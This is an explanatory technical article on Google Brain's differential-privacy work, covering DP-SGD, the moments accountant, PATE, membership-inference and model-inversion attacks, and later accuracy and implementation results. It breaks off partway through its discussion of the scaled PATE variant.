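# DP-SGD, PATE and TensorFlow Privacy: Google Brain's work on private machine learning

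## How trained models leak their training data, and what differential privacy promises

DP-SGD and PATE are methods for training a neural network on sensitive records, such as medical files or private photographs, with a mathematical limit on how much the finished network can reveal about any one record. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, adds noise to the training steps. PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, trains models on the private data and keeps them secret, then releases another model that learned from their noisy votes. Google later released TensorFlow Privacy, software for DP-SGD, and in 2025 it released VaultGemma, a language model trained with DP-SGD.

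Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) presented DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* at a security conference in Vienna that October. Six of the seven authors listed their affiliation simply as Google; the seventh, Ian Goodfellow, had done the work there and since moved to OpenAI. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced PATE the same year in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Nicolas Papernot was a student at Pennsylvania State University and an intern at Google. Martín Abadi, Goodfellow and Kunal Talwar listed their affiliation as Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, and Úlfar Erlingsson listed his as Google. A follow-up, *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018), came entirely out of Google Brain.

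A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The networks in these papers had between tens of thousands and millions of them. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the program draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss for each one, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It averages these gradients, moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, and repeats. Every example therefore influences the parameters, and ordinary training doesn't limit how much influence a single example can have.

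### Two attacks

By 2015 there was evidence that an outsider could recover some of that influence from a trained model. That year, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face-recognition models, which take a photograph and return a confidence score for each person in the training set. The attacker starts with a name and a blank image, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score for that name. This is gradient descent run on the image instead of the parameters, for up to 5,000 rounds. The models had been trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Paid online workers then tried to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, or answered that none matched. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the target was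 among the five, they identified that person up to 87% of the time. The two more complex models produced blurrier faces, and workers were less accurate with them, though still at least twice as accurate as guessing.

Both of the 2016 Google papers cite this attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) points out that the method produces an average of whatever characterises a class. In face recognition each class is one person, so the average looks like that person. When Shokri and colleagues ran the same method on a classifier of airplanes, cats, trucks and the like, it produced nothing recognisable. Papernot and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the attack when they describe it as revealing individual faces from the training data.

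Their own attack, which they call membership inference, has a narrower aim. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, for example, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to behave differently on their training examples than on new ones, typically making more confident predictions. To learn what this difference looks like, the attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data to imitate the target. Because the attacker chose the shadow models' training sets, they can label each output as coming from a record that was in the set or one that wasn't. They then train an ordinary classifier on these labeled outputs and apply it to the target's output.

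The attack's median accuracy against models trained on 10,000 shopping records was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge records, it was over 70%. Random guessing would score 50%. Simple defences helped only partly. In a test on a locally trained hospital model, returning only the top label cut the attack's accuracy from 83% to 73%. A heavy penalty on large parameters cut it to 52%, close to chance, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 55% to 35%.

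Shokri and colleagues posted their paper in the same month that DP-SGD appeared, so it can hardly have prompted that work. The next year, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) reviewed DP-SGD and PATE in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*. They used the two attacks to illustrate the threats they wanted to prevent, extraction of training data and tests of membership. They concentrated on membership because it has an exact mathematical form and because extraction seems, at least intuitively, harder.

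The Google researchers also had to decide how much access to assume an attacker has. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, while a white-box attacker can also read its parameters. Some defences work only against black-box attacks. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to steps of 0.05 was enough to spoil their black-box reconstructions, but they saw no obvious equivalent for white-box attacks. The Google researchers assumed white-box access throughout, because people can inspect the models stored on their phones and other devices. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can, so a guarantee against white-box attacks also covers black-box attacks with any number of queries. For DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues also allowed for an attacker who controls every training record except the one being protected, since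 anyone may contribute to crowdsourced data.

### The definition

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the training procedure and not of any particular model that comes out of it. Call two datasets d and d′ adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise the same. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

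Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

In training, an outcome is a complete set of parameters. The inequality must hold with either dataset on the left, so neither adding nor removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by much more than a factor of e^ε. Smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, no record could have any effect, so the model would learn nothing from the data.

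The term δ is often read as the probability that the ε bound fails. Abadi and colleagues recommend a value below 1/N for a dataset of N records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/N. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the usual choice of δ = 10⁻⁵ is below this limit. In their 2017 overview, Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that a failure could plainly reveal one or a few training records, and that neither DP-SGD nor PATE could detect it. They left open whether this was a real danger or an artefact of the theory.

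The guarantee depends on what counts as a record, called the privacy unit. In the DP-SGD experiments, the unit was one image with its label. It could also be everything one person contributed, which gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to achieve.

The standard way to satisfy the definition is to compute something and add noise. How much noise depends on the sensitivity of the computation, the most that one record can change the result. For a count of patients with a given diagnosis the sensitivity is 1. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is σ times the sensitivity, and a single use of it is (ε, δ)-differentially private if ε < 1 and

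δ ≥ (4/5) · exp(−(σε)²/2).

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ must be about 9.5. A hospital could therefore publish its count with an error of about ten patients in either direction, which hardly matters if the true count is 10,000 but makes the statistic useless if it is 12.

Training a network takes many computations on the same data, and the privacy loss accumulates. By the basic composition rule, the ε's of successive computations add up, and so do the δ's, even when each computation depends on earlier results. Ten thousand training steps at ε = 0.01 each would come to ε = 100. A privacy accountant is the procedure that tracks this total, and much of the progress in DP-SGD came from finding tighter bounds on it.

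Related records weaken the guarantee too. If one person contributed k records, or someone's record appears k times, the ε for the whole group is k times as large. Applying the inequality k times shows that δ also grows, to δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The face-recognition models above learned each person from seven photographs, so a guarantee for each photograph would be weaker for the person. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per photograph, the person would have ε = 3.5 and δ of about 0.0005. With ε = 2 per photograph, the person would have ε = 14 and δ of about 1.9, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. An analysis of a specific algorithm can sometimes give a tighter bound than this general formula.

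### What a given ε allows

A worked example on the blog *Ted is writing things* assumes the strongest attacker imaginable, one who knows every record except the target's and only has to decide whether the target is in the dataset. The attacker starts with some suspicion, called the prior, and then sees the trained model. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* uses the form of Bayes' rule in which the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this model with the target's record divided by the probability of getting it without. If we ignore δ, differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. With a prior of 50%, or odds of one to one, the attacker's certainty can therefore reach at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

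| ε | Largest factor on the odds (e^ε) | Highest certainty from a 50% prior | Highest certainty from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) works out Bayesian guarantees of this kind for attackers with arbitrary side information, and shows that a suitable form of them still holds when δ is not zero.

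These figures are upper bounds. Real attackers usually know far less, and an algorithm may leak less than its bound permits, so a large ε means a weak guarantee but not necessarily a leaky model. The last row still matters because both of the 2016 papers report results at an ε of about 8. Shokri and colleagues wrote that differentially private models are secure "by construction" against attacks like theirs. That holds at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 8 the definition alone guarantees almost no protection against an attacker as well informed as these figures assume.

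The same looseness appears in commercial claims. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who claims that differential privacy makes re-identification impossible. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use the technique, but it has lacked agreed standards. NIST did not finalize its guidance on how to judge such claims until March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*).

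Even a very small ε does not protect anything an attacker could have learned from other people's records. Fredrikson and other colleagues had earlier shown that a model for dosing the drug warfarin lets an attacker infer a patient's genetic marker from the patient's dose and medical history. Shokri and colleagues observe that this works almost as well on patients who were never in the training data. The model has learned a true relation between genes and dosage, and would have learned it without any given patient's record. A patient may well consider the inference intrusive, but no useful model can prevent it, and differential privacy is not designed to.

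The guarantee also doesn't cover what people type or upload to a model in use; protecting those inputs calls for cryptography. Nor does it stop someone from stealing the raw training data from the disk. To guard against such theft, Abadi and colleagues suggest access controls, limits on how long data is kept, and deletion.

### Why the problem was open in 2016

Earlier work had produced strong privacy guarantees for convex models, mostly small and simple ones whose loss has no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. For some of these models, one can bound how far the final parameters move when a single record changes, and add noise once, after training. No useful bound of this kind existed for deep networks. According to Abadi and colleagues, adding enough noise for the worst case would have made the model useless.

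Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, trained deep networks with differential privacy. In their system, between 30 and 150 participants each keep their own data and train their own copy of the network. Each uploads a selected fraction of its parameter changes to a shared server after limiting every value to a fixed range and adding noise. The paper won a Test-of-Time Award ten years later at the conference where it first appeared, according to NUS School of Computing's *A Decade of Impact* (2025).

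The problem was that Shokri and Shmatikov plotted accuracy against the privacy budget per parameter, and their convolutional network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, had 313,546 parameters. It reached a reported accuracy of about 92% at an ε above 2 per parameter. Papernot and colleagues multiplied that ε by some 300,000 parameters and concluded that, "naively", the total exceeds 600,000. This figure could be too high, because it assumes that a participant uploads every parameter, or too low, because it leaves out repeated passes through the data, and Shokri and Shmatikov set their budget for one pass at a time. Abadi and colleagues, using the measure they preferred, put the total for MNIST at more than several thousand per participant. The difference between these totals doesn't matter in practice, since an ε of only 20 would already let the attacker in the example above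 go from 50% to within a few billionths of certainty. For DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues aimed at a single-digit ε for the whole network.

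## DP-SGD: clipping and adding noise to every gradient step

To reach a single-digit ε, Abadi and colleagues added noise at each training step rather than to the finished parameters. One example's effect on the finished parameters is hard to bound, but each step uses only an average of per-example gradients, so capping the length of each gradient limits how much any example can change the average. Training uses the data only through these averages, with noise added. Further computation on a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee, so the guarantee for the noisy averages also covers the finished parameters and every intermediate version of the model.

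Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published a private form of stochastic gradient descent with noisy gradients in 2013, and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta followed in 2014 with an analysis for convex problems. Abadi and colleagues cite both earlier papers and describe their own work as modifying and extending this approach, especially in how they track privacy loss.

### One training step

The algorithm's three main settings are the clipping bound C, the noise multiplier σ and the lot size L. A "lot" is the group of examples used to compute one update. Abadi and colleagues distinguish it from a batch, which in their paper is the smaller group that fits in memory at once.

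1. Pick each of the N training examples independently with probability q = L/N, which gives a lot of L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each example in the lot.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. Gradients longer than C shrink to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
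5. Divide by L and move the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

The reference values for the MNIST experiments were C = 4, σ = 4 and L = 600, with the bound of 4 applied to each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, a gradient of length 10 is multiplied by 0.4 to bring its length down to 4. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum of the gradients by at most 4, and the average by at most 4/600, or about 0.0067. The noise on each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 16/600, or about 0.027, which is four times the largest change one example can make to the average.

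In a network with 70,000 parameters, roughly the size of the MNIST one, the noise vector has a length of about 7, which is more than the average of the clipped gradients can reach, since that is at most 4. Training still works because the noise is drawn afresh at every step and tends to cancel out over thousands of steps, while a pattern shared by many examples keeps moving the parameters in the same direction.

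If C is too small, the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true one, but raising C also increases the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. A larger lot reduces the effect of the noise but raises q, which increases the privacy loss at each step. The team found that the best lot size was roughly √N, but not for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. There √N is about 224, but even lots of 600 gave poor results, and the team needed lots of 2,000 or more.

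### Adding up the privacy cost

One such step reveals little, and the hard part is bounding what 10,000 of them reveal together. The best general tool in 2016 was the strong composition theorem, which gives much smaller totals than adding up the ε's. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant uses the particular shape of Gaussian noise, which the theorem does not use because it applies to any private algorithm.

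It starts from the privacy loss. For adjacent datasets d and d′ and an outcome o, this is

c(o) = log( Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o] ),

the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by which an attacker updates their odds. Since the outcome is random, so is the loss: most training runs give a small one and a few unlucky runs a large one. An ε and a δ describe only the tail of this distribution. An accountant that keeps just those two numbers for each step discards the rest, and its totals come out too large.

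The moments accountant instead computes, for a range of whole numbers λ, the log moment

α(λ) = log E[exp(λ · c(o))],

taking the worst case over all adjacent datasets and all earlier outputs. The larger λ is, the more weight falls on rare, large losses.

Log moments are useful because they add. The probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, so the loss for a whole run is the sum of the losses at each step. The noise at each step is independent, so the expectation of exp(λ · c) for the run is at most the product of the worst-case expectations for the steps. Taking logarithms gives

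α(λ) for the run ≤ α₁(λ) + α₂(λ) + … + α_T(λ),

where T is the number of steps. This holds even though each step starts from parameters that earlier steps produced.

Markov's inequality converts the total back into ε and δ. It bounds the probability that a positive quantity reaches some threshold by the quantity's mean divided by the threshold. Applied to exp(λc), it gives

Pr[c ≥ ε] = Pr[exp(λc) ≥ exp(λε)] ≤ exp(α(λ) − λε).

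Call the outcomes with c ≥ ε bad. For all other outcomes the likelihood ratio is below e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires, and the bad ones can add no more than their own total probability. The run is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private with

δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

Every λ gives a valid bound, so the accountant takes the smallest. Abadi and colleagues found that they needed no λ above 32.

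It remains to find α(λ) for one step. In the worst case the attacker knows every other record, and the protected example's gradient has the full length C. The problem then has only one dimension. In units of C, a step without the example releases a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the example is in the dataset, the mean is still 0 with probability 1 − q, because the example probably missed the lot, and it is 1 with probability q. For q = 0.01 the two cases are almost indistinguishable. When one expands the moment in powers of the difference between the two distributions, the first-order term vanishes because both distributions have a total probability of 1. The leading term is therefore proportional to q²:

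α(λ) ≤ q²λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q)σ²) + smaller terms.

Abadi and colleagues illustrate the result with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, which amounts to 100 passes through the data, or epochs. The leading term comes to about 0.063 · λ(λ + 1) for the whole run. Setting exp(α(λ) − λε) equal to 10⁻⁵ and solving for ε gives

ε = 0.063(λ + 1) + 11.5/λ,

which is smallest when λ is 13 or 14, at about 1.77. When Abadi and colleagues computed the moments by numerical integration, they got 1.26. Nearly all of the difference comes from a simplification. Their formula in effect uses 2/σ², or 0.125, where the proof has exp(1/σ²) − 1, or about 0.065. With the sharper value, the hand calculation gives 1.26 too.

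For the same run, the strong composition theorem gives ε = 9.34, compared with 1.26 from the moments accountant. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that an example was in the training data could become 78% sure at ε = 1.26 and 99.99% sure at ε = 9.34. The trained model is the same in both cases, but the moments accountant gives a tighter bound on its privacy loss. After 400 epochs, the moments accountant gives 2.55 and strong composition gives 24.22. Quadrupling the length of training roughly doubles the moments accountant's ε, in line with the paper's main theorem, in which ε grows with q√T/σ. The random sampling matters as much as the accounting, because ε would be above 400 if an example took part in all 10,000 steps at the same noise multiplier.

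Most later work expresses the same idea as Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov, one of the DP-SGD authors, set out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017). An algorithm satisfies it at order a > 1 with cost r if, for all adjacent d and d′,

(1/(a − 1)) · log E[exp((a − 1) · c(o))] ≤ r.

With a = λ + 1, the left side is α(λ)/λ. The bounds at each order add up over the steps, and a total of r converts to ordinary differential privacy with ε = r + log(1/δ)/(a − 1). Bun and Steinke (2016) independently arrived at a closely related definition in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that privacy proofs are "notoriously" prone to bugs. A draft, *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), formalizes this part of the theory in a proof assistant,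 software that checks every step of a proof.

### The 2016 experiments and later progress

For MNIST, Abadi and colleagues used a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 60 with a private form of principal component analysis, which counted toward the same privacy budget. The network's test accuracy was 90% at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The private networks did almost equally well on training and test images, whereas in ordinary training the gap between the two grew with each epoch. Making the hidden layer larger didn't reduce accuracy, which surprised the researchers because more parameters mean more noise in total.

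CIFAR-10 was harder. The researchers first trained the whole network on CIFAR-100, a similar set with different images and classes, which they treated as public. They then kept its convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and retrained only the upper layers on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. Accuracy was 67% at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8. The same procedure without noise reached 80%, the same network trained normally on CIFAR-10 86%, and the best networks of the time about 96.5%. Choosing privacy in 2016 therefore meant losing more accuracy than the comparison with 80% suggests.

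The largest later advance came from DeepMind, where De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with no other data. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* reports 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, when the previous best was 71.7% at a slightly smaller ε. Several researchers had argued that large networks were unsuited to DP-SGD because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. The DeepMind team used very large batches and averaged the parameters over the course of training. They averaged each image's gradient over several distorted copies before clipping, so the copies still counted as one example. They also replaced batch normalisation, a standard component that mixes information between the images in a batch and so makes it impossible to bound one image's influence. Their ε does not include the privacy loss from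 the many trial runs they used to tune these settings.

In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network on computer-generated noise patterns, which contain no personal data. This helped most when the privacy budget was small.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Other training images | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
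|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | – | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| De and colleagues | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | generated patterns | 72.3% | – | 81.9% | – |
| De and colleagues | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

With pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, the gap on CIFAR-10 almost closes, though people disagree about whether such images should count as public. Without such pretraining, the gap is still wide on harder tasks. De and colleagues reached only 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 when they trained on ImageNet itself from scratch. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues still described a large accuracy gap for DP-SGD, even at moderate budgets, in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (July 2026). Their own method reaches 88.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, but it protects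 only the images and assumes that the labels are public, so the figure doesn't belong in the table.

On MNIST, by contrast, DP-SGD has little room left to improve. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) collects results ranging from 96.4% accuracy at ε = 1 to 98.6% at ε = 8, and the higher figure is slightly above the non-private baseline of 2016.

Progress on these benchmarks is a limited guide to how well DP-SGD works on the sensitive data it is meant for. Mokhtari and colleagues tried De and colleagues' techniques on chest X-rays and on retinal photographs of people with diabetes, with mixed results. On the retinal images they measured AUC, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%. At ε = 8, their best model without public data scored 67.4%, and their best with ImageNet pretraining scored 80.8%. The best published non-private result was 95.1%. Much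 of that gap isn't due to noise, since their pretrained model scored only 83.6% without privacy. But a hospital considering DP-SGD would still be comparing it with a much better non-private model.

### The cost of per-example gradients

DP-SGD is also slower than ordinary training. Standard software is fast largely because it computes the average gradient of a batch directly, without forming each example's gradient, but clipping requires the length of each one. In 2016 TensorFlow had no efficient way to compute per-example gradients for convolutional layers, which helps explain why Abadi and colleagues used convolutional layers from a pretrained network. Even so, they reported that the time per epoch on CIFAR-10 rose from about 40 seconds to 180. They also varied the lot size, so per-example gradients may not account for the whole increase.

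In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) measured how much DP-SGD slows training and increases memory use on modern hardware. With Opacus, a widely used DP-SGD library for the PyTorch framework, training processed 2.6 to 8 times fewer images per second than ordinary training, depending on the network. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients, which took 681 milliseconds instead of 164. DP-SGD also needed more memory per image. For one mid-sized network, a graphics processor that could handle 268 images at once in ordinary training could handle only 35 with DP-SGD.

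Ghost clipping avoids much of this overhead by computing each gradient's length without storing the gradient, then reweighting the examples' losses so that a second backward pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients. It roughly halved the slowdown and brought the number of images per pass back up to 257. The researchers' own version, written in Google's JAX, was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch, though comparing across two frameworks probably makes it look better than it is. The final version of the paper won a best-paper award in March 2026. According to the announcement, FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*, the method is up to twice as fast as standard libraries such as Opacus.

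Apart from the time spent on each image, private training takes more computation because it gets its best accuracy from larger batches and more epochs.

### Shuffled data

A more serious problem is that the proof of the privacy guarantee assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example enters every lot independently with probability q. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that in practice they shuffled the data and divided it into lots of equal size, and that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Shuffling is faster and fits standard software, so most later implementations also shuffled the data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

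*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues at Google, 2024) showed that shuffling can give a much weaker privacy guarantee than Poisson sampling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the best available accountant gives an ε below 1.96 with Poisson sampling (a Rényi accountant gives 3.43). With shuffling, ε is above 10.99, practically the same as if the data had stayed in a fixed order. More noise lowers both figures, but a gap remains. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

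If all lots are the same size, their sums can reveal which one contains the protected example. Suppose the attacker knows that every other example contributes −1 to its lot's sum and that the protected example, if present, contributes +1. A lot of 100 ordinary examples sums to −100, while the protected example's lot sums to −98, or to −99 if a blank has replaced the example. If the noise is small, the attacker can identify that lot in either case, and shuffling no longer hides the example's position. Under Poisson sampling, the other examples fall into lots independently of the protected one, so they don't reveal its position.

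This is a worst case, built from gradients that a real network may never produce. It doesn't prove that any particular shuffled model leaks more than its developers reported, but it does mean that their privacy proof doesn't cover that model. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to many epochs and gives an exact formula for training on data in a fixed order, which is never more private than training on shuffled data. For the 100-epoch run that the moments accountant put at ε = 1.26, the formula gives about 13.2. If the lots in that run came from shuffling, one can safely report 13.2 but not 1.26. The same caveat applies to the ε values for the 2016 experiments.

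In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues found that shuffled and Poisson-sampled training gave similar accuracy at the same noise level. Poisson lots vary in size, but fast hardware and compilers work best when every batch has the same shape. They therefore set a maximum size well above the average and fill smaller lots with blank examples of zero weight. In the rare case that a lot exceeds the maximum, they drop examples at random and account for this in the privacy analysis. They also spread the sampling over many machines so that it works for datasets too large for one computer's memory.

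In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) assign each example to one randomly chosen lot per epoch, independently of the others. Each example appears exactly once per epoch, as with shuffling, but the lot sizes vary, so knowing the other examples' lots doesn't reveal the protected example's lot. In the settings they tested, accuracy was comparable to that of shuffling, and the privacy guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. The guarantee is harder to compute, though, and they had to estimate it by simulation.

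## PATE: learning from a noisy vote of separately trained models

DP-SGD changes every step of training. PATE leaves training alone and adds noise only to the predictions of the models trained on private data. Other researchers had already pooled the predictions of such models, but the closest earlier method, by Hamm, Cao and Belkin, guaranteed privacy only for a narrow class of simple classifiers. Papernot and colleagues removed that restriction with this procedure:

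1. Split the private data into disjoint parts and train a separate model, called a teacher, on each. Any learning method will do.
2. Take an unlabelled input from a public dataset, let every teacher predict its class, and count the votes for each class.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to each count and release only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public inputs, then train a new model, the student, on those inputs and the released labels.
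5. Publish the student and keep the teachers secret.

Laplace noise is usually close to zero, and its probability density falls exponentially with distance from zero. The main experiments used 250 teachers and γ = 0.05, so the noise had a scale of 1/γ, or 20 votes.

Each record belongs to only one teacher, so adding or removing it changes at most one vote. If that vote changes, one class's count falls by 1 and another's rises by 1. Each of these shifts changes the probability of a given winner by a factor of at most e^γ, so releasing one label is (2γ, 0)-differentially private. A larger γ means less noise and therefore weaker privacy. Papernot and colleagues write at one point that a large γ gives a strong guarantee, which contradicts their theorem. They also put the privacy loss per label in the main experiments at ε = 0.05, where the theorem gives 0.1.

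PATE trains a student model for public use rather than letting the public query the teachers through the noisy vote. Every answer from the teachers adds to the privacy loss, so public queries would eventually exhaust the privacy budget. The teachers are also trained without any privacy protection, so anyone who obtained their parameters might recover private records. The student is trained only on public inputs and noisy labels, so an attacker can query it without limit or inspect its parameters with no further privacy loss.

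### Why agreement makes a vote cheap

The bound of 2γ assumes the worst case, in which one vote could decide the winner. If 200 of 250 teachers agree, changing one vote makes almost no difference to the result, and Papernot and colleagues found a way to count such votes as cheaper. They first bound the probability p that noise produces a different winner:

p ≤ sum over the losing classes of (2 + γΔ) / (4 · exp(γΔ)),

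where Δ is the number of votes by which the leading class is ahead of the losing class. Take ten classes and γ = 0.05, and suppose the votes split 200 to 50 between two classes. The runner-up contributes 0.13% to the bound and the eight classes with no votes contribute 0.11% together, so p is at most about 0.2%. If the votes split 130 to 120, the bound is about 40%.

The moments accountant from DP-SGD then turns p into a privacy cost. For each released label, the log moment satisfies

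α(λ) ≤ log[ (1 − p) · ((1 − p)/(1 − e^(2γ)p))^λ + p · e^(2γλ) ].

The first term covers the case where the leading class wins. An adjacent dataset would almost certainly have produced the same winner, so an attacker learns very little from this outcome. The second term covers all other outcomes. These are unlikely, but they could reveal as much as the worst case allows.

At λ = 8, the highest value the researchers used, the 200 to 50 vote adds about 0.005 to the accountant's total. For the 130 to 120 vote, the formula gives 0.68, which is worse than the general bound of 2γ²λ(λ + 1) = 0.36, so the accountant adds 0.36, about 70 times as much as for the 200 to 50 vote.

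For 100 MNIST labels at δ = 10⁻⁵, adding up the worst-case privacy losses gives ε = 10, and the strong composition theorem lowers this to 5.80. The data-dependent analysis gives 2.04. Most of that comes from converting moments to ε rather than from the votes. The conversion adds log(1/δ)/λ, which is at least 1.44 when λ is no higher than 8. Papernot and colleagues also used random forests, a method based on decision trees, to predict whether diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. They reported ε = 1.44 after 500 labels, the lowest value their accountant could give, so the teachers must have been almost unanimous on nearly every patient.

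The drawback is that ε now depends on the teachers' votes, and therefore on the private data, so publishing its exact value could reveal something about a record. Adding noise to ε solves this, but in the worst case one record could change a teacher's vote on every query, and hiding such a large change would take a lot of noise.

Papernot and colleagues therefore used smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007. This technique measures how much changing one teacher could alter the privacy loss, given the actual votes. It repeats the measurement for sets of votes that differ from the actual ones by one teacher, two teachers and so on, discounts each result by a constant factor for each additional teacher, and takes the largest value. If most votes are lopsided, many teachers would have to change before any vote had a high privacy loss, so little noise is enough.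 The amount of noise itself reveals little, because smooth sensitivity differs only slightly between adjacent datasets.

In 2016 the researchers nevertheless reported the exact values of ε. They estimated that publishing them safely would require noise with a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN.

### Results with few labels

Each label from the teachers weakens the privacy guarantee, so the student must learn from as few as possible. Papernot and colleagues got the best results with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminator is also the student. It learns to put labelled images in their correct class, unlabelled real images in any of the real classes, and generated images in an extra class. This lets it learn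 what digits look like without using more labels.

On MNIST, the average teacher was 83.86% accurate and the noisy vote was 93.18% accurate. The student trained on 9,000 images, only 100 of them labelled, and reached 98.00% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.18% for an ordinary network trained on all the private data. With 1,000 labels, ε rose to 8.03 and accuracy to 98.10%, a gain of one image in a test set of 1,000. The student needed more labels on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Its accuracy was 82.72% with 500 labels at ε = 5.04 and 90.66% with 1,000 labels at ε = 8.19, compared with 92.80% without privacy.

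PATE's MNIST result is better than DP-SGD's 95% at ε = 2, but PATE had two advantages. It started from a stronger network, and its student had thousands of "public" images taken from MNIST's own test set, while DP-SGD used no public images on MNIST. Those images came from the same source as the private ones. A hospital or bank may have no public data that resembles its own records so closely.

Papernot and colleagues also tried giving the student more information per query. Releasing the teachers' full class probabilities instead of the winning class improved accuracy too little to justify the extra privacy loss. Querying the inputs the student was least certain about raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points for the same number of labels, but the GAN approach still worked better.

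### Declining to answer

The 2016 experiments used clean datasets with at most ten classes. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on a harder task, Glyph, in which the student recognises 150 symbols drawn in many computer fonts. At least 10% of the images have the wrong label, and some classes are five times as common as others. The researchers divided about 65 million images among 5,000 teachers, 13,000 to each.

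"Scalable Private Learning with PATE" (2018) replaced the Laplace noise in the vote with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values much less often, and called the new version GNMax. If one class leads another by eight standard deviations of the noise, the trailing class wins about 4 times in 100,000 with Laplace noise and about 8 times in a billion with Gaussian noise. The difference matters more with 150 classes, because each losing class is another chance for a large noise value to produce the wrong winner.

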